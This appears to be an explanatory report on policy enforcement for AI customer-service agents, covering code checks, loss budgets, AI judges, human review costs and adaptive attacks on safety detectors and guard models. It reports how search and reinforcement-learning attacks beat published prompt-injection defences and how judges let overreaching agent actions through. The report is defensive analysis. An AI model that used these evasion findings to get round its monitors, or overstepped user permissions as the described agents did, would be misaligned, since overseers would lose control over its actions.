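If an AI judge will sometimes be wrong, the company can arrange its other checks to limit the damage. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google, does this for general-purpose assistants. Before the assistant starts a task, a language model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, but no outside documents. It then writes a formal policy that sets out which tools the assistant may call, in what order and with what details. Where code can't decide a condition, the policy can include a marked yes-or-no question for an AI judge.

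For example, a user asks the assistant to summarise a file and email the summary to Alice. Code ensures that the assistant reads the right file and sends one email, to Alice's address. The judge decides only whether the email is a faithful summary.

An action must satisfy both the code and the judge. If *F* is the set of actions the code permits and *J* the set the judge accepts, the assistant may take only actions in

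*F* ∩ *J*,

which can never be larger than *F*. An attacker who completely fools the judge can do anything in *F*, but nothing outside it. A SCOPE program doesn't guarantee this, because its code can combine the answers in any way, and one wrong answer may turn a block into permission.

Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien by assuming that the attacker controls the assistant and that every AI check on its actions wrongly returns "yes". They then looked for any permitted sequence of tool calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. Sapien's policies ruled out 93% to 95% of 949 attacks on AgentDojo, compared with 83% to 87% for a simple list of permitted tools. Toolathlon has longer tasks, and its attacks misuse tools that the task requires. Sapien ruled out 65% of 212 attacks on Toolathlon, while the list ruled out 32%. On a smaller Toolathlon sample, Sapien's figure ranged from 62.5% to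 85%, depending on the model.

More than 80% of the remaining attacks on each benchmark depended on meaning, such as what a file or an email said. Code could not decide those cases, and the test assumed that the judge would get them wrong. In practice a judge might stop some of them, but the test doesn't measure how many.

Assistants with Sapien completed only one to five fewer of the 97 AgentDojo tasks than assistants with no policy, but they took much longer. An average task took 66 to 144 seconds with Sapien, depending on the model, compared with 12 to 62 seconds without it. Most of the extra time went into writing a new policy for each task, which an airline with a fixed policy would not need to do.

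Some of the false blocks came from small mismatches, such as a policy that required the name "London Luxury Hotel" when the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury". On AgentDojo, 11 of the 20 tasks with a blocked call failed, often because the assistant had no other way to make the required change. An explanation helps an agent recover only if the policy permits another way to do the job.

For clause E, code could check that the customer has authenticated, cap any credit at $100 and send it only to her own account. The judge would decide only whether her story matches the airline's written examples of hardship. Somebody who fooled the judge would get $100 in travel credit.

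### Caps on what a wrong decision can cost

The airline can choose that $100 limit without defining hardship. To enforce it, code compares an amount with a number, and it can do the same for totals. Suppose the airline allows each customer one hardship credit a year and replaces the monthly limit in the earlier example with a limit of $300 a day for all customers together. However many false stories the judge accepts, the loss from these credits is then at most

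daily limit × number of days until the airline stops the fraud.

If the airline stops it within three days, it loses at most $900. If stopping it takes 44 days, the time between the breach and its discovery in the Instagram case, the airline loses at most $13,200. Better monitoring therefore reduces the maximum loss even if the judge doesn't improve.

Someone with ten accounts can get around the limit per customer and collect ten credits, though requiring a paid booking on each account makes this more expensive. The daily limit works however many accounts an attacker has, but the attacker can use up the $300 every morning. The airline can send any further claims to a human instead of refusing them, though customers in real hardship will then have to wait.

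### A reserve for every action

Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, proposes a more detailed version of this idea, based on insurance. Each action uses up part of a fixed budget according to how much it might cost:

1. The software puts the action into one of seven classes, using recorded properties such as whether it moves money and whether the company can undo it. It ignores the agent's own description.
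2. It calculates a reserve, which is a cautious estimate of how much more the action could lose than a safe alternative.
3. If the remaining budget covers the reserve, the software deducts it and runs the action. Otherwise it takes the safe alternative.

The reserve stays spent even if nothing goes wrong. With airline examples added, the classes are:

| Class | Example | If the budget is too small |
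|---|---|---|
| Reading | Look up a booking | Runs anyway, with no reserve |
| Adding a record | Save an internal note | Runs anyway, with no reserve |
| Small payment | Issue a $20 voucher | Runs anyway, with no reserve |
| Reversible change | Update an address | Software records the proposed change |
| Irreversible change | Delete an account | Software logs the proposal |
| Large payment | Issue a $500 refund | A human reviews a draft |
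| Commitment to an outsider | Email a customer | A human takes over |

Letting small payments run without a reserve creates an obvious loophole. In one of Chen's tests, a single $500 refund needed a reserve of 675 and exceeded the budget of 500. Ten $50 coupons, each small enough to need no reserve, paid out the same $500. Chen closes the loophole by adding up all payments to a customer over a period and basing the reserve on the total *E*:

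reserve = 1.5 × (*E* − 50), or zero if *E* is below 50.

The ten coupons now need the same reserve as the refund, 675. The formula also deals with the earlier attempt to avoid clause B by splitting a $130 refund, because the reserve is 120 whether the assistant makes one payment or three.

Chen's software also checks the budget for a whole group of payments before it makes any of them. This works if the software knows about the whole group in advance. If a customer asks for one coupon at a time, the software approves the first seven, which total $350 and need a reserve of 450. It rejects the eighth, which would raise the reserve to 525 and exceed the budget.

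When an action's possible loss is uncertain, its reserve may be too small. If the chance that reserve *s* is too small is at most *α*ₛ, the chance that at least one reserve is too small is at most the sum of all the *α*ₛ. An airline that wants 99% confidence over 100 actions could allow each reserve a failure chance of 1 in 10,000. It would need good data to estimate such rare losses, and an attacker might cause losses unlike any in the data. The airline doesn't need such an estimate for the cap on hardship credits, because a $100 credit can't cost more than $100 in credit.

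Chen tried the system on five invented customer-service scenarios, including a routine refund and a request to delete an account. The loss figures count refunds that should not have gone out and genuine requests the system refused.

| Budget | Share of the agent's authority released | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | $13 |
| 400 | 63% | $52 |
| 700 | 77% | $147 |
| 1,000 | 100% | $302 |

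The smallest budget gave the lowest loss, so on these figures the airline would do best to let the agent do very little. That conclusion depends on the cost the simulation assigns to refusing a genuine customer. A real airline would need its own estimate of that cost before choosing a budget, and Chen warns against treating the results as figures for the industry.

### Delays and reversible actions

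A delay gives the airline time to correct a wrong decision before losing money on it. If hardship credits become usable only after 48 hours, staff can look for groups of nearly identical stories and cancel the credits. But this requires staff to check the claims, and the woman who needs to visit her mother in hospital has to wait.

Travel credit is safer than a bank transfer for the same reason, since the airline can cancel it until the customer spends it. Reversibility also affects the budgets in Chen's tests. Releasing half of the agent's authority required a budget of 289 in the refund simulation and 6,457 in a database where the agent could delete entire tables. The gap depends on the losses Chen assigned, but a larger budget makes sense for damage that nobody can undo.

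### Harms that a cap does not reach

A single disclosure can do harm that the airline can't undo, such as when the assistant gives a passenger's home address to a man she is hiding from. A limit of one record a day would reduce the number of people exposed, but it would not protect her. Chen's system does not price privacy losses or protect against data theft. Reading a record needs no reserve, although the software keeps a separate budget for reads so that the company can review them.

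Limits on tools also don't cover what the assistant says. In the AgentDojo test of Sapien, 36% of the successful attacks had the same goal, to make the assistant output a particular sentence. An airline's assistant could likewise repeat a medical detail from someone's hardship claim. If the assistant needs that record to do its job, something has to check each reply before the customer sees it.

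## What AI review of the remaining policies costs

An AI judge can read the assistant's replies and apply clauses D and E, for which no exact mechanical rule exists. Even if every customer is honest, each verdict costs the airline money and takes time, and some verdicts will be wrong.

### Model calls and delay

PolicyGuard, the judge that Kang and colleagues built, reviews any tool call that would change a record before the call runs. A language model reads the whole conversation and the policy, works through a checklist for that tool, and then passes or blocks the call. If it blocks the call, it reports to the agent what is missing, such as the customer's consent. PolicyGuard does not review calls that only look something up.

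The judge raised the share of 50 airline tasks that the agent completed in all four attempts from 46% to 58% with GPT 5.4, from 72% to 78% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 48% to 60% with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The researchers behind *NOMOS* built their own version of this judge and compared it with their compiled gate over 250 simulated airline conversations:

| | Compiled gate | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
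| Model calls for enforcement | 0 | 347 |
| Average time per conversation | 21.3 seconds | 37.1 seconds |
| Tasks completed per attempt | 47.6% | 47.2% |
| Tasks completed in all five attempts | 32.0% | 38.0% |

Neither difference in completed tasks was statistically significant, but the judge made the average conversation 74% longer, which comes to about 11 extra seconds per judge call. The agent probably spent some of that time trying again, because the judge refused 173 of the 347 calls. An 11-second wait would bother a caller on the telephone, though it may not bother a customer waiting for a refund by chat.

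The airline can't save much by showing the judge less. When Kang and colleagues removed the conversation from what the judge read, it blocked every change in 104 runs where the task required one. The judge therefore has to read the policy and the conversation so far for each verdict, which may come to 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). At an assumed price of $2 per million tokens, each verdict costs one cent. Splitting the policy into questions for a smaller model, as Mazza and Levi did, can lower the cost.

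### Errors on rules that code could check

*AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon's cloud division, tested how well AI judges enforce simple company rules. The rules covered ten subjects, including limits on amounts, access to other people's records and actions that need two approvals. Every violation used a tool that the agent was allowed to use, so a judge had to detect that the tool was used in a way that broke a rule, such as to make a transfer above the $500 limit.

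The main test had 535 cases with a violation and 535 without. Below, misses are the share of cases with a violation in which a forbidden call ran, and false blocks are the share of cases without a violation in which the judge stopped something.

| Judge | Misses | False blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.5% | 5.2% |
| GPT-6-luna | 16.6% | 15.1% |
| Phi-4 | 15.0% | 28.4% |
| PolicyGuard-4B (unrelated to Kang and colleagues' judge) | 32.5% | 2.8% |
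| Qwen3-14B, best of three prompts for false blocks | 19.6% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training on similar cases | 8.2% | 7.5% |

When the agent had the policy in its instructions and no separate judge, it let through 14.8% of violations and refused 8.8% of permitted requests. Some of the judges did worse than the agent on both measures.

Code could have decided every one of these cases, because Shang and colleagues kept only those on which their checking code reached a definite verdict. The results are a good reason to write a mechanical check whenever a clause allows one. They are weaker evidence about clauses D and E, where a judge's error rate could well be higher. A language model wrote the requests to cause violations, so the miss rates may differ from those for honest mistakes.

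False blocks add up over a long conversation. If a judge wrongly stops 2% of permitted actions and its errors are independent, the chance that it stops at least one of 15 is

1 − 0.98¹⁵ ≈ 26%.

Shang and colleagues saw a more extreme version of this on a second benchmark, where each record had about 15 steps. Their trained judge wrongly blocked something in two thirds of the compliant records, though there were only 18.

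The text given to the judge also affects how often it wrongly blocks calls. When Kang and colleagues gave their judge the generated checklist without the policy text, it caught the same violations but blocked 60% of the calls it reviewed, up from 44%, because it could no longer tell when a checklist item didn't apply.

### Error rates of a judge in daily use

The most detailed figures from a deployed judge come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Users can approve risky commands themselves or use auto mode, which leaves the decision to an AI judge. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026 (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a judge that works in two passes. The first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it blocks,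 the judge reviews the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding.

| | Harmless actions stopped, of 10,000 real ones | Overreaching actions let through, of 52 real ones | Data leaks let through, of 1,000 invented ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second pass removes about 95% of the false blocks but more than doubles the misses. It also keeps costs down because its slow reasoning runs only on the few actions that the first pass flags.

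The 17% is the most relevant figure for a company worried about honest errors, because those 52 actions came from agents that were trying to help and went too far. It is also the least certain figure, since with 52 cases the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The sample includes only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged later, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the judge might treat this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Clause D raises the same difficulty, since the judge has to decide how much a customer actually asked for.

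Other tests may give very different results. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an independent test on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which 81% of the actions that should have been stopped went through. Many never reached the judge because the agent made them by editing project files, which auto mode allows without review. This is a second-hand account of a test designed to be hard, so it doesn't refute the 17%. An airline would be unwise to assume either figure applies to its own judge.

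### A ceiling on better instructions

Anthropic tried to reduce the misses by rewording the judge's instructions, but found no change that did more good than harm. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a similar experience with a judge that rated the quality of software.

The judge gave each of 54 code directories a score from 1 to 5, and Wahi compared its scores with reference scores. After each round, the judge's instructions were revised based on its errors, and it scored the same directories again.

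| Round | Change | Exact matches, of 54 | Average error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original scoring guide | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Tighter definitions, to discourage generous scores | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Maximum scores for code with certain memory faults | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Added reasoning steps to verify the score | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Maximum scores for a similar fault in user interfaces | 23 | 0.72 |
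| 6 | Reasons first, score last | 28 | 0.57 |

Four rounds of rewriting the scoring guide achieved almost nothing. The sixth round changed only the order of the answer, putting the reasons before the score. Because a language model writes its answer from beginning to end, reasons written first can influence the score instead of only justifying it.

The experiment is small, so the final gain of five directories over the previous round, or three over the original, could be partly luck. Senior engineers scored only 15 of the 54 directories. A language model tuned to agree with them scored the other 39, so most of the scores the judge had to match came from another model.

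Still, Shang and colleagues' results suggest the same thing. Without training, Qwen3-14B missed 24.5% of violations when it decided in a single step and 16.1% when the prompt broke the decision into parts. Changing how an AI judge decides may help more than describing the right verdict in more detail.

### Verdicts that change

An AI judge may give a different verdict when it reviews the same case again. Wahi found that repeating an unchanged test usually moved the total by at most one case, but individual verdicts can change in ways that cancel out in the total. In Mazza and Levi's repeated runs, even strong models often changed their answers on individual items.

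Changing the model can make a much larger difference. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests judges on 24 pairs of requests for the same operation, where the right verdict depends on what somebody has authorised. One model judged both requests correctly in 4 pairs, another in 20 and a third in 23. *NOMOS* reports that the share of tasks completed in all five attempts fell from 38% to 16% when a model running on the researchers' own machines replaced the judge's original one. A company that wants to keep customers' conversations in-house might have to accept a similar drop.

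An update that improves an AI judge overall can still make some of its verdicts worse. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, found ways to get past the judge in Claude Code, and Anthropic then gave the judge more information about its surroundings. On new test attacks, the revised judge caught about half of those the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. An airline can look for such reversals by testing each new version on a fixed set of past cases before accepting it. Clause A doesn't carry this risk, because its code gives the same answer until somebody edits it.

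### A daily bill

Suppose the airline's agents attempt 100,000 actions a day. Mechanical checks settle 90% of them, and the other 10% go to an AI judge at $0.01 each. The judge is unsure about 2% of those and passes them to a person, who costs $5 per case. If *N* is the number of actions, *j* the share that reaches the judge, *c* the price of a verdict, *e* the share of judged actions that a person reviews and *h* the cost of that review, the daily bill is

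*N* × *j* × (*c* + *e* × *h*) = 100,000 × 0.10 × ($0.01 + 0.02 × $5) = $1,100.

The judge accounts for $100 and people for $1,000. If each review takes six minutes, the bill changes with the escalation rate as follows:

| Share of judged actions sent to a person | Cases a day | Hours of review | Daily bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 20 | 2 | $200 |
| 1% | 100 | 10 | $600 |
| 2% | 200 | 20 | $1,100 |
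| 5% | 500 | 50 | $2,600 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 100 | $5,100 |
| 16% | 1,600 | 160 | $8,100 |

Human review costs more than the model when the escalation rate exceeds *c*/*h*, which is 0.2% here. Doubling the price of the model would add $100 a day, while one more percentage point of escalation would add $500. It can therefore make sense to spend more on the judge to reduce escalations. If the airline ran the judge five times on each action and this halved the escalation rate to 1%, the daily bill would fall to $1,000.

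The higher rates in the table are realistic. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tested two models that decide which permissions an agent needs for a task. At their most permissive settings, one handled 84% of tasks automatically and the other 90%, leaving 16% and 10% for somebody else.

The choice of rate also affects how many violations are missed. Shang and colleagues let their judges ask for verification instead of blocking. With the prompt that produced the fewest false blocks, the untrained Qwen3-14B flagged 97% of violating calls, either by blocking them or by asking for verification. It still let 20% of violating cases through because it often asked for verification when it should have blocked. Sending every flagged call to a person would stop most of those violations, if the person decided correctly. But the judge also flagged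 6.6% of permitted calls, so the reviews would cost about $3,300 a day for the airline's 10,000 judged actions.

Fleming, Kundu and Kompella (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model*, propose that an AI judge rate the risk of a request and its own uncertainty, and that a person review the request if either rating exceeds a set threshold. The paper, from Cisco, reports no measurements, and the method works only if the judge reports high uncertainty when it is likely to be wrong. In many of Anthropic's misses, the judge found what looked like consent and stopped there.

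The bill also leaves out the cost of wrong verdicts. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 judged actions are violations that cost $50 each, a false block costs $20, and the final verdicts have Anthropic's error rates. The judge then misses 17 violations, which cost $850, and wrongly blocks about 40 permitted actions, which costs $800. The total of $1,650 is more than the $1,100 for review. About a third of all blocks would be mistakes, despite a false-block rate of only 0.4%, because permitted actions are so much more common than violations.

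### What tired reviewers catch

The $1,000 for human work is worth spending only if the reviewers are careful. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of the permission requests they see. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through a coding session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the ordinary requests. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The AI judge blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

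Anthropic sells the product that performed best in this comparison. Also, the testers' main task was to write code, and they worked in a test environment where a mistake could not damage anything of their own. A refund manager whose job is to review doubtful claims should do better. Even so, if three people shared the airline's 200 daily cases, each would see about 67, and the testers had largely stopped looking before they reached that many.

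The airline can measure this problem by copying the experiment and adding a few invented claims that clearly break the policy to each day's queue. It can then see how many its reviewers catch and whether the number falls by late afternoon. It can also change what reviewers see. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its individual requests, perhaps because a plan gives them something to think about. Fleming and colleagues recommend showing the reviewer why the case was escalated.

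Human review also makes customers wait. If managers work from nine to five, a customer who asks for hardship credit at six in the evening waits at least 15 hours. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes human review as the bottleneck for companies that run many agents at once. Hiring more reviewers shortens the queue, but an airline that wants to answer requests at night has to pay for a night shift.

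### Explaining a verdict to an auditor

When code blocks a refund under clause B, the record can be short: the amount was $130, the limit is $50, and no approval was on file. An auditor can check each fact and repeat the calculation. A judge's record under clause E might be a paragraph on why unpaid leave did not amount to hardship. It may be easier to read, but the auditor can't confirm that those reasons produced the verdict.

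An AI judge can also give convincing reasons for a bad verdict. One of the code libraries in Wahi's tests contained working passwords and discarded every error without reporting it. The judge gave it 4 out of 5 and praised the error handling as "defensive". A reviewer who read only the explanation would probably have agreed with the score.

Fleming and colleagues propose logging each request with the judge's decision and its estimates of risk and uncertainty. The airline would also need to record the model's version, its instructions and the exact text it read. An auditor could then rerun the case, unless the supplier had withdrawn the model, but the verdict might change. Having the model write its reasons before its verdict, as in Wahi's sixth round, at least prevents it from making them up afterwards.

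### Rules alone, or a judge behind the rules

Microsoft chose to avoid these drawbacks in its Agent Governance Toolkit, software that checks agents' actions before they take them. Microsoft's *ADR 0004* (2026), a record of the design decision, rules out using language models to allow or deny actions. Microsoft wants decisions that are reproducible, easy to audit and require little enough computation to be made before every action. It accepts that any nuanced reading of text must then happen elsewhere, for instance when people draft the rules or review the results of trial runs.

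*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) takes a similar view of agents that manage computer infrastructure. It assumes that an attacker already controls the agent and argues that no safeguard should depend on a model behaving well.

Of the reasons Microsoft gives, reproducibility matters more to an airline than speed, particularly if a customer disputes a decision or a regulator asks about it. Microsoft says a model adds a delay of tens to hundreds of milliseconds, which nobody in a chat would notice, although the fuller review in *NOMOS* took much longer.

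Clauses D and E then go unenforced, as do the requirements about tone and unsupported statements that Hong and colleagues could not assign to code. Companies that rely on ready-made settings leave more of their policies unenforced. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compares the security rules that programmers write for Claude Code with the product's built-in controls. An automatic count matched 16.6% of the rules to a control, and human checks suggest that the true share is lower. "Never commit secrets", for example, depends on what a file contains, which the built-in permission patterns don't inspect.

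An airline that follows Microsoft can still enforce clause E by having code require a manager's approval for every goodwill credit. If there are 500 genuine hardship claims a month as well as the 500 false ones in the earlier example, reviewing all 1,000 at $5 each would cost $5,000 a month. The airline expected to lose the same amount through the AI judge's misses, so human review of every claim would save money only if the judge was worse than assumed or its false blocks were expensive. Clause D is harder to enforce this way, because a manager would have to read replies before customers saw them.

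The alternative is to put an AI judge behind the mechanical checks. In Wahi's version, as with Sapien, the judge can add false blocks but can't permit anything the code forbids.

Claude Code also applies its rules first, but many of those rules allow an action without sending it to the AI judge. This saves money, but a rule that is too broad can let dangerous actions skip review. Anthropic found that nearly half of active users of the command-line version had created rules that let the agent run almost anything. Auto mode now ignores such rules, because the most dangerous commands would otherwise never reach the judge.

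The airline would spend least by letting code decide clauses A, B and C and calling the judge only when the assistant proposes compensation. But the assistant can break clause D in an ordinary reply, so full enforcement requires the judge to read every message as well. If that raised the number of judged items from 10,000 to 100,000 a day, the daily bill would rise from $1,100 to $11,000 at the same prices and escalation rate.

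## Adaptive white-box attacks and what they show about AI judges

The 17% miss rate in the airline's cost estimate came from honest mistakes, so it doesn't apply to a customer who studies the judge and keeps changing a false story until it works.

### Goal, control, knowledge and budget

An attacker has a goal, control over some of what the judge reads, some knowledge of the judge, and a budget. Under clause E, the goal might be a $100 credit for a hardship that never happened. The attacker controls the chat messages and any uploaded documents, but not the verdict, the judge's instructions or the airline's records. The budget might be 20 attempts or a weekend of work on one claim.

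An adaptive attacker designs the attack for a specific defence and revises it after each failure. How well this works depends partly on what the attacker can learn from each attempt. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish three levels of access:

| Access | What the attacker can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | The model's weights and internal calculations | The airline uses a judge that anyone can download |
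| Scores | The model's output and its numerical confidence | A supplier's service returns "87% likely to be a violation" |
| Verdicts only | The final answer | A customer sees whether the credit arrives |

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. An attacker who has them can calculate how changing the text would affect the verdict, without sending the airline anything. White-box tests usually assume the attacker also knows the judge's instructions and the checks around it. This assumption goes back to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works.

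An attacker can adapt without white-box access. A customer who learns only that a claim failed can still change the story and try again.

### Why a fixed test set says little about an attacker

Suppose the airline tests its judge on 1,000 false hardship stories and the judge accepts 20 of them. The 2% miss rate is a fair estimate for similar stories from people who know nothing about the judge. But an attacker needs only one false story that the judge accepts. At least 20 exist, and the attacker can reuse any of them.

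*Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested detectors, which are models that look for prompt injection, and found that the attacks they missed were about as dangerous as the ones they caught. Attacks that the detectors confidently passed succeeded 39% to 44% of the time against the model they protected. The caught attacks would have succeeded 37% to 46% of the time. The airline therefore has little reason to assume that the attacks its judge misses would have failed anyway.

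Researchers first learned to distrust fixed tests while working on image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image altered so that a classifier mislabels it. Many published defences did well against existing attacks, but Athalye and colleagues in 2018 and Tramèr and colleagues in 2020 showed that such defences failed against attacks designed for them, and variants of simple, known attacks were often enough. Training a classifier on a fixed collection of attacks gave little lasting protection. Generating new attacks throughout training worked better, but only against the kinds of attack generated.

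Nasr, Tramèr and colleagues think language model researchers have forgotten this lesson. Developers typically test a defence on a published list of old attacks or run a general-purpose attack program with a small budget.

### Twelve defences before and after adaptation

To show how much this matters, the fourteen researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, attacked 12 published defences of four types:

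- **Prompting** (Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO) adds text that is meant to keep the model on its task or stop it from giving harmful answers.
- **Training** (Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign) teaches the model to resist examples of attacks.
- **Detectors** (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor) are separate models that flag suspicious text. They are the closest of the four to an AI judge.
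- **Secret checks** (Data Sentinel, MELON) rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know.

Some of these defences are meant to stop prompt injection, and others to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get harmful content out of the model.

The researchers used four classes of attack, all of which improve an attempt over several rounds. Gradient-based attacks use the model's internal calculations, and the researchers ran one against RPO only. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model on feedback from the defended system, in this case over 32 sessions of five attempts per item. Search programs keep the most promising attempts and have a language model revise them, with a limit of 800 queries per scenario. The fourth class was attacks by people, more than 500 of whom took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. For each defence, the researchers picked the attacks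 they thought most likely to work.

They tested seven of the defences on AgentDojo, the benchmark of hidden instructions, with several models. For two of those models, the table compares a fixed attack from the benchmark with the adaptive search. All figures are percentages.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack succeeded | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search succeeded | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack succeeded | GPT-5 Mini, search succeeded | Gemini 2.5 Pro, ordinary tasks completed |
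|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 0 | 75 | 74 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 0 | 47 | 75 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 0 | 69 | 73 |
| Protect AI | 15 | 90 | 0 | 81 | 39 |
| PromptGuard | 26 | 94 | 0 | 75 | 72 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 0 | 49 | 39 |
| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 0 | 56 | 59 |
| MELON | 0 | 89 | 0 | 71 | 58 |

The other five defences did no better. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% success rate for attacks on AgentDojo, and the search raised it to 96%. Reinforcement learning attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, 100% against Circuit Breakers, and in every case the researchers tried against StruQ and Data Sentinel. For most of the 12 defences, the attack success rates originally reported were near zero.

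The results for GPT-5 Mini show how a fixed test can mislead. The fixed attack never worked on this model, even without a defence. Anyone who added one of the seven defences and ran that test would have measured a 0% success rate, even though the defence had contributed nothing to it. The search succeeded in 47% to 81% of scenarios. Spotlighting and PIGuard seem to have helped, since they reduced the rate from 75% to less than 50%. With only about 80 scenarios, smaller differences could be due to chance.

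PIGuard resisted the attacks best of the detectors, but with it in place Gemini completed only 39% of ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without it. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would keep its advantage over the other detectors if someone adjusted it to block fewer harmless texts. They also found that combining several detectors did not stop their attacks, so a company may not be able to fix a weak judge by adding another. They still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

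Successful searches typically took 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and the defence, which was a small share of the queries allowed. The search didn't need the models' weights, and against the detectors it received only their confidence scores and verdicts. The one gradient-based attack succeeded 96% of the time against RPO, slightly less often than reinforcement learning did. Most of this evidence is therefore about attackers who adapt, with little about white-box access.

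### What human attackers added

Human contestants and the search program attacked the same 29 scenarios. At least one contestant succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% with up to 800 queries per scenario. The comparison favours the contestants because many of them worked on each scenario and the search ran only once. Among the three contestants who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

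Most submissions failed. In one challenge, only 0.4% of those against MELON succeeded. The same contest can therefore have a success rate below 1% when counted by submission and 100% when counted by scenario. If an attacker loses little by failing, the rate per scenario is the better guide to a company's losses.

Some systems decide which actions an agent will take before it reads any untrusted text, much as Sapien writes its policy before the assistant opens outside documents. Nasr and colleagues deliberately left these systems out of their experiments because the attacks could not have succeeded in most of the chosen scenarios. Such systems suit fewer tasks, since an agent often has to read something before it can decide what to do. But where they do fit, a better search for attacks does not help the attacker, just as it does not help against the check for a manager's approval under clause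 B.

### Measurements on guard models

A guard model is a language model trained to classify requests or replies as safe or unsafe. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts, of which 1,300 came from public collections and 145 were new. The table shows, for five of the models, accuracy on each group of prompts and the share of all harmful prompts caught.

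| Guard model | Public prompts (%) | New prompts (%) | All harmful prompts caught (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0 | 33.8 | 82.0 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1 | 41.5 | 78.0 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8 | 46.9 | 77.1 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2 | 49.7 | 49.9 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1 | 24.8 | 21.8 |

Qwen3Guard scored highest on public prompts, but its score also fell the most. It may have seen some of the public prompts in training, though Young can't prove this.

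Part of the drop for some models comes from a different mix of prompts. Of the 145 new prompts, 135 were harmful, whereas the public group included hundreds of harmless ones. LlamaGuard-3-8B lets nearly everything through, so it scores well on harmless prompts and badly on harmful ones, whether old or new. The different mix probably explains most of its fall. The mix can't explain the fall for Qwen3Guard, which caught 82% of harmful prompts overall.

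Two of the guards also wrote an ordinary answer instead of a verdict in more than a tenth of their responses each, and some of these answers contained the harmful material the guards were supposed to block. A company's software has to allow for this failure. Treating anything other than a clear "safe" as a block would at least stop the request.

Young's prompts were new but fixed, so the results don't show how much an attacker could gain by adapting. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, measured that gain against a defence that strengthens the model's tendency to refuse when a detector finds a harmful prompt. The defence's effectiveness is therefore limited by the detector's accuracy. An attack on the refusal mechanism alone failed, but when the attack targeted the whole system, including the detector, its success rate rose from 3.7% to 15.3%.

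Adaptive attacks don't always work. On a model with a different internal design, the same kind of detector caught all 100 attacked prompts, and only 1% of the attacks succeeded. Even the 15.3% is far below Nasr and colleagues' rates, though the two teams used different attacks and budgets. But Kanwat (2026) reports in *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* that attackers who had the weights of a specially hardened guard got past it on 49 of 50 items.

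### Whether a company's attackers would have this access

The airline could object that its customers are not like these attackers. They don't have the judge's weights or see its confidence scores, and anyone who files 800 hardship claims will attract attention. Even the contestants had an advantage over customers, because the contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it worked.

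The objection is a good reason not to read these success rates as forecasts. An airline with a private judge, authenticated customers and a limit on claims should expect far fewer successes per attempt. But keeping its defences secret protects it less than it might think. The search beat MELON with one open-weight model 76% of the time with no knowledge of the defence, and 95% of the time with full knowledge. The contestants also got through, although the organisers didn't tell them which defences they faced, or whether they faced any.

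Many companies also use judges that attackers can download. All ten guard models in Young's test are publicly available, as are three of the four detectors that Nasr and colleagues attacked. An airline that runs an open-weight judge to keep customers' conversations in-house gives attackers white-box access to the model, though not to the airline's policy text. Attackers can then practise on their own computers, where the airline can't count their attempts or lock their accounts.

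The policy text may not stay secret either. Employees, contractors and software suppliers can read it, and any of them could leak it. The assistant may also repeat parts of it when explaining a block to a customer. A company can replace a leaked password in minutes, but if attackers learn which stories the judge accepts, the company has to change the judge or its instructions and then test it again.

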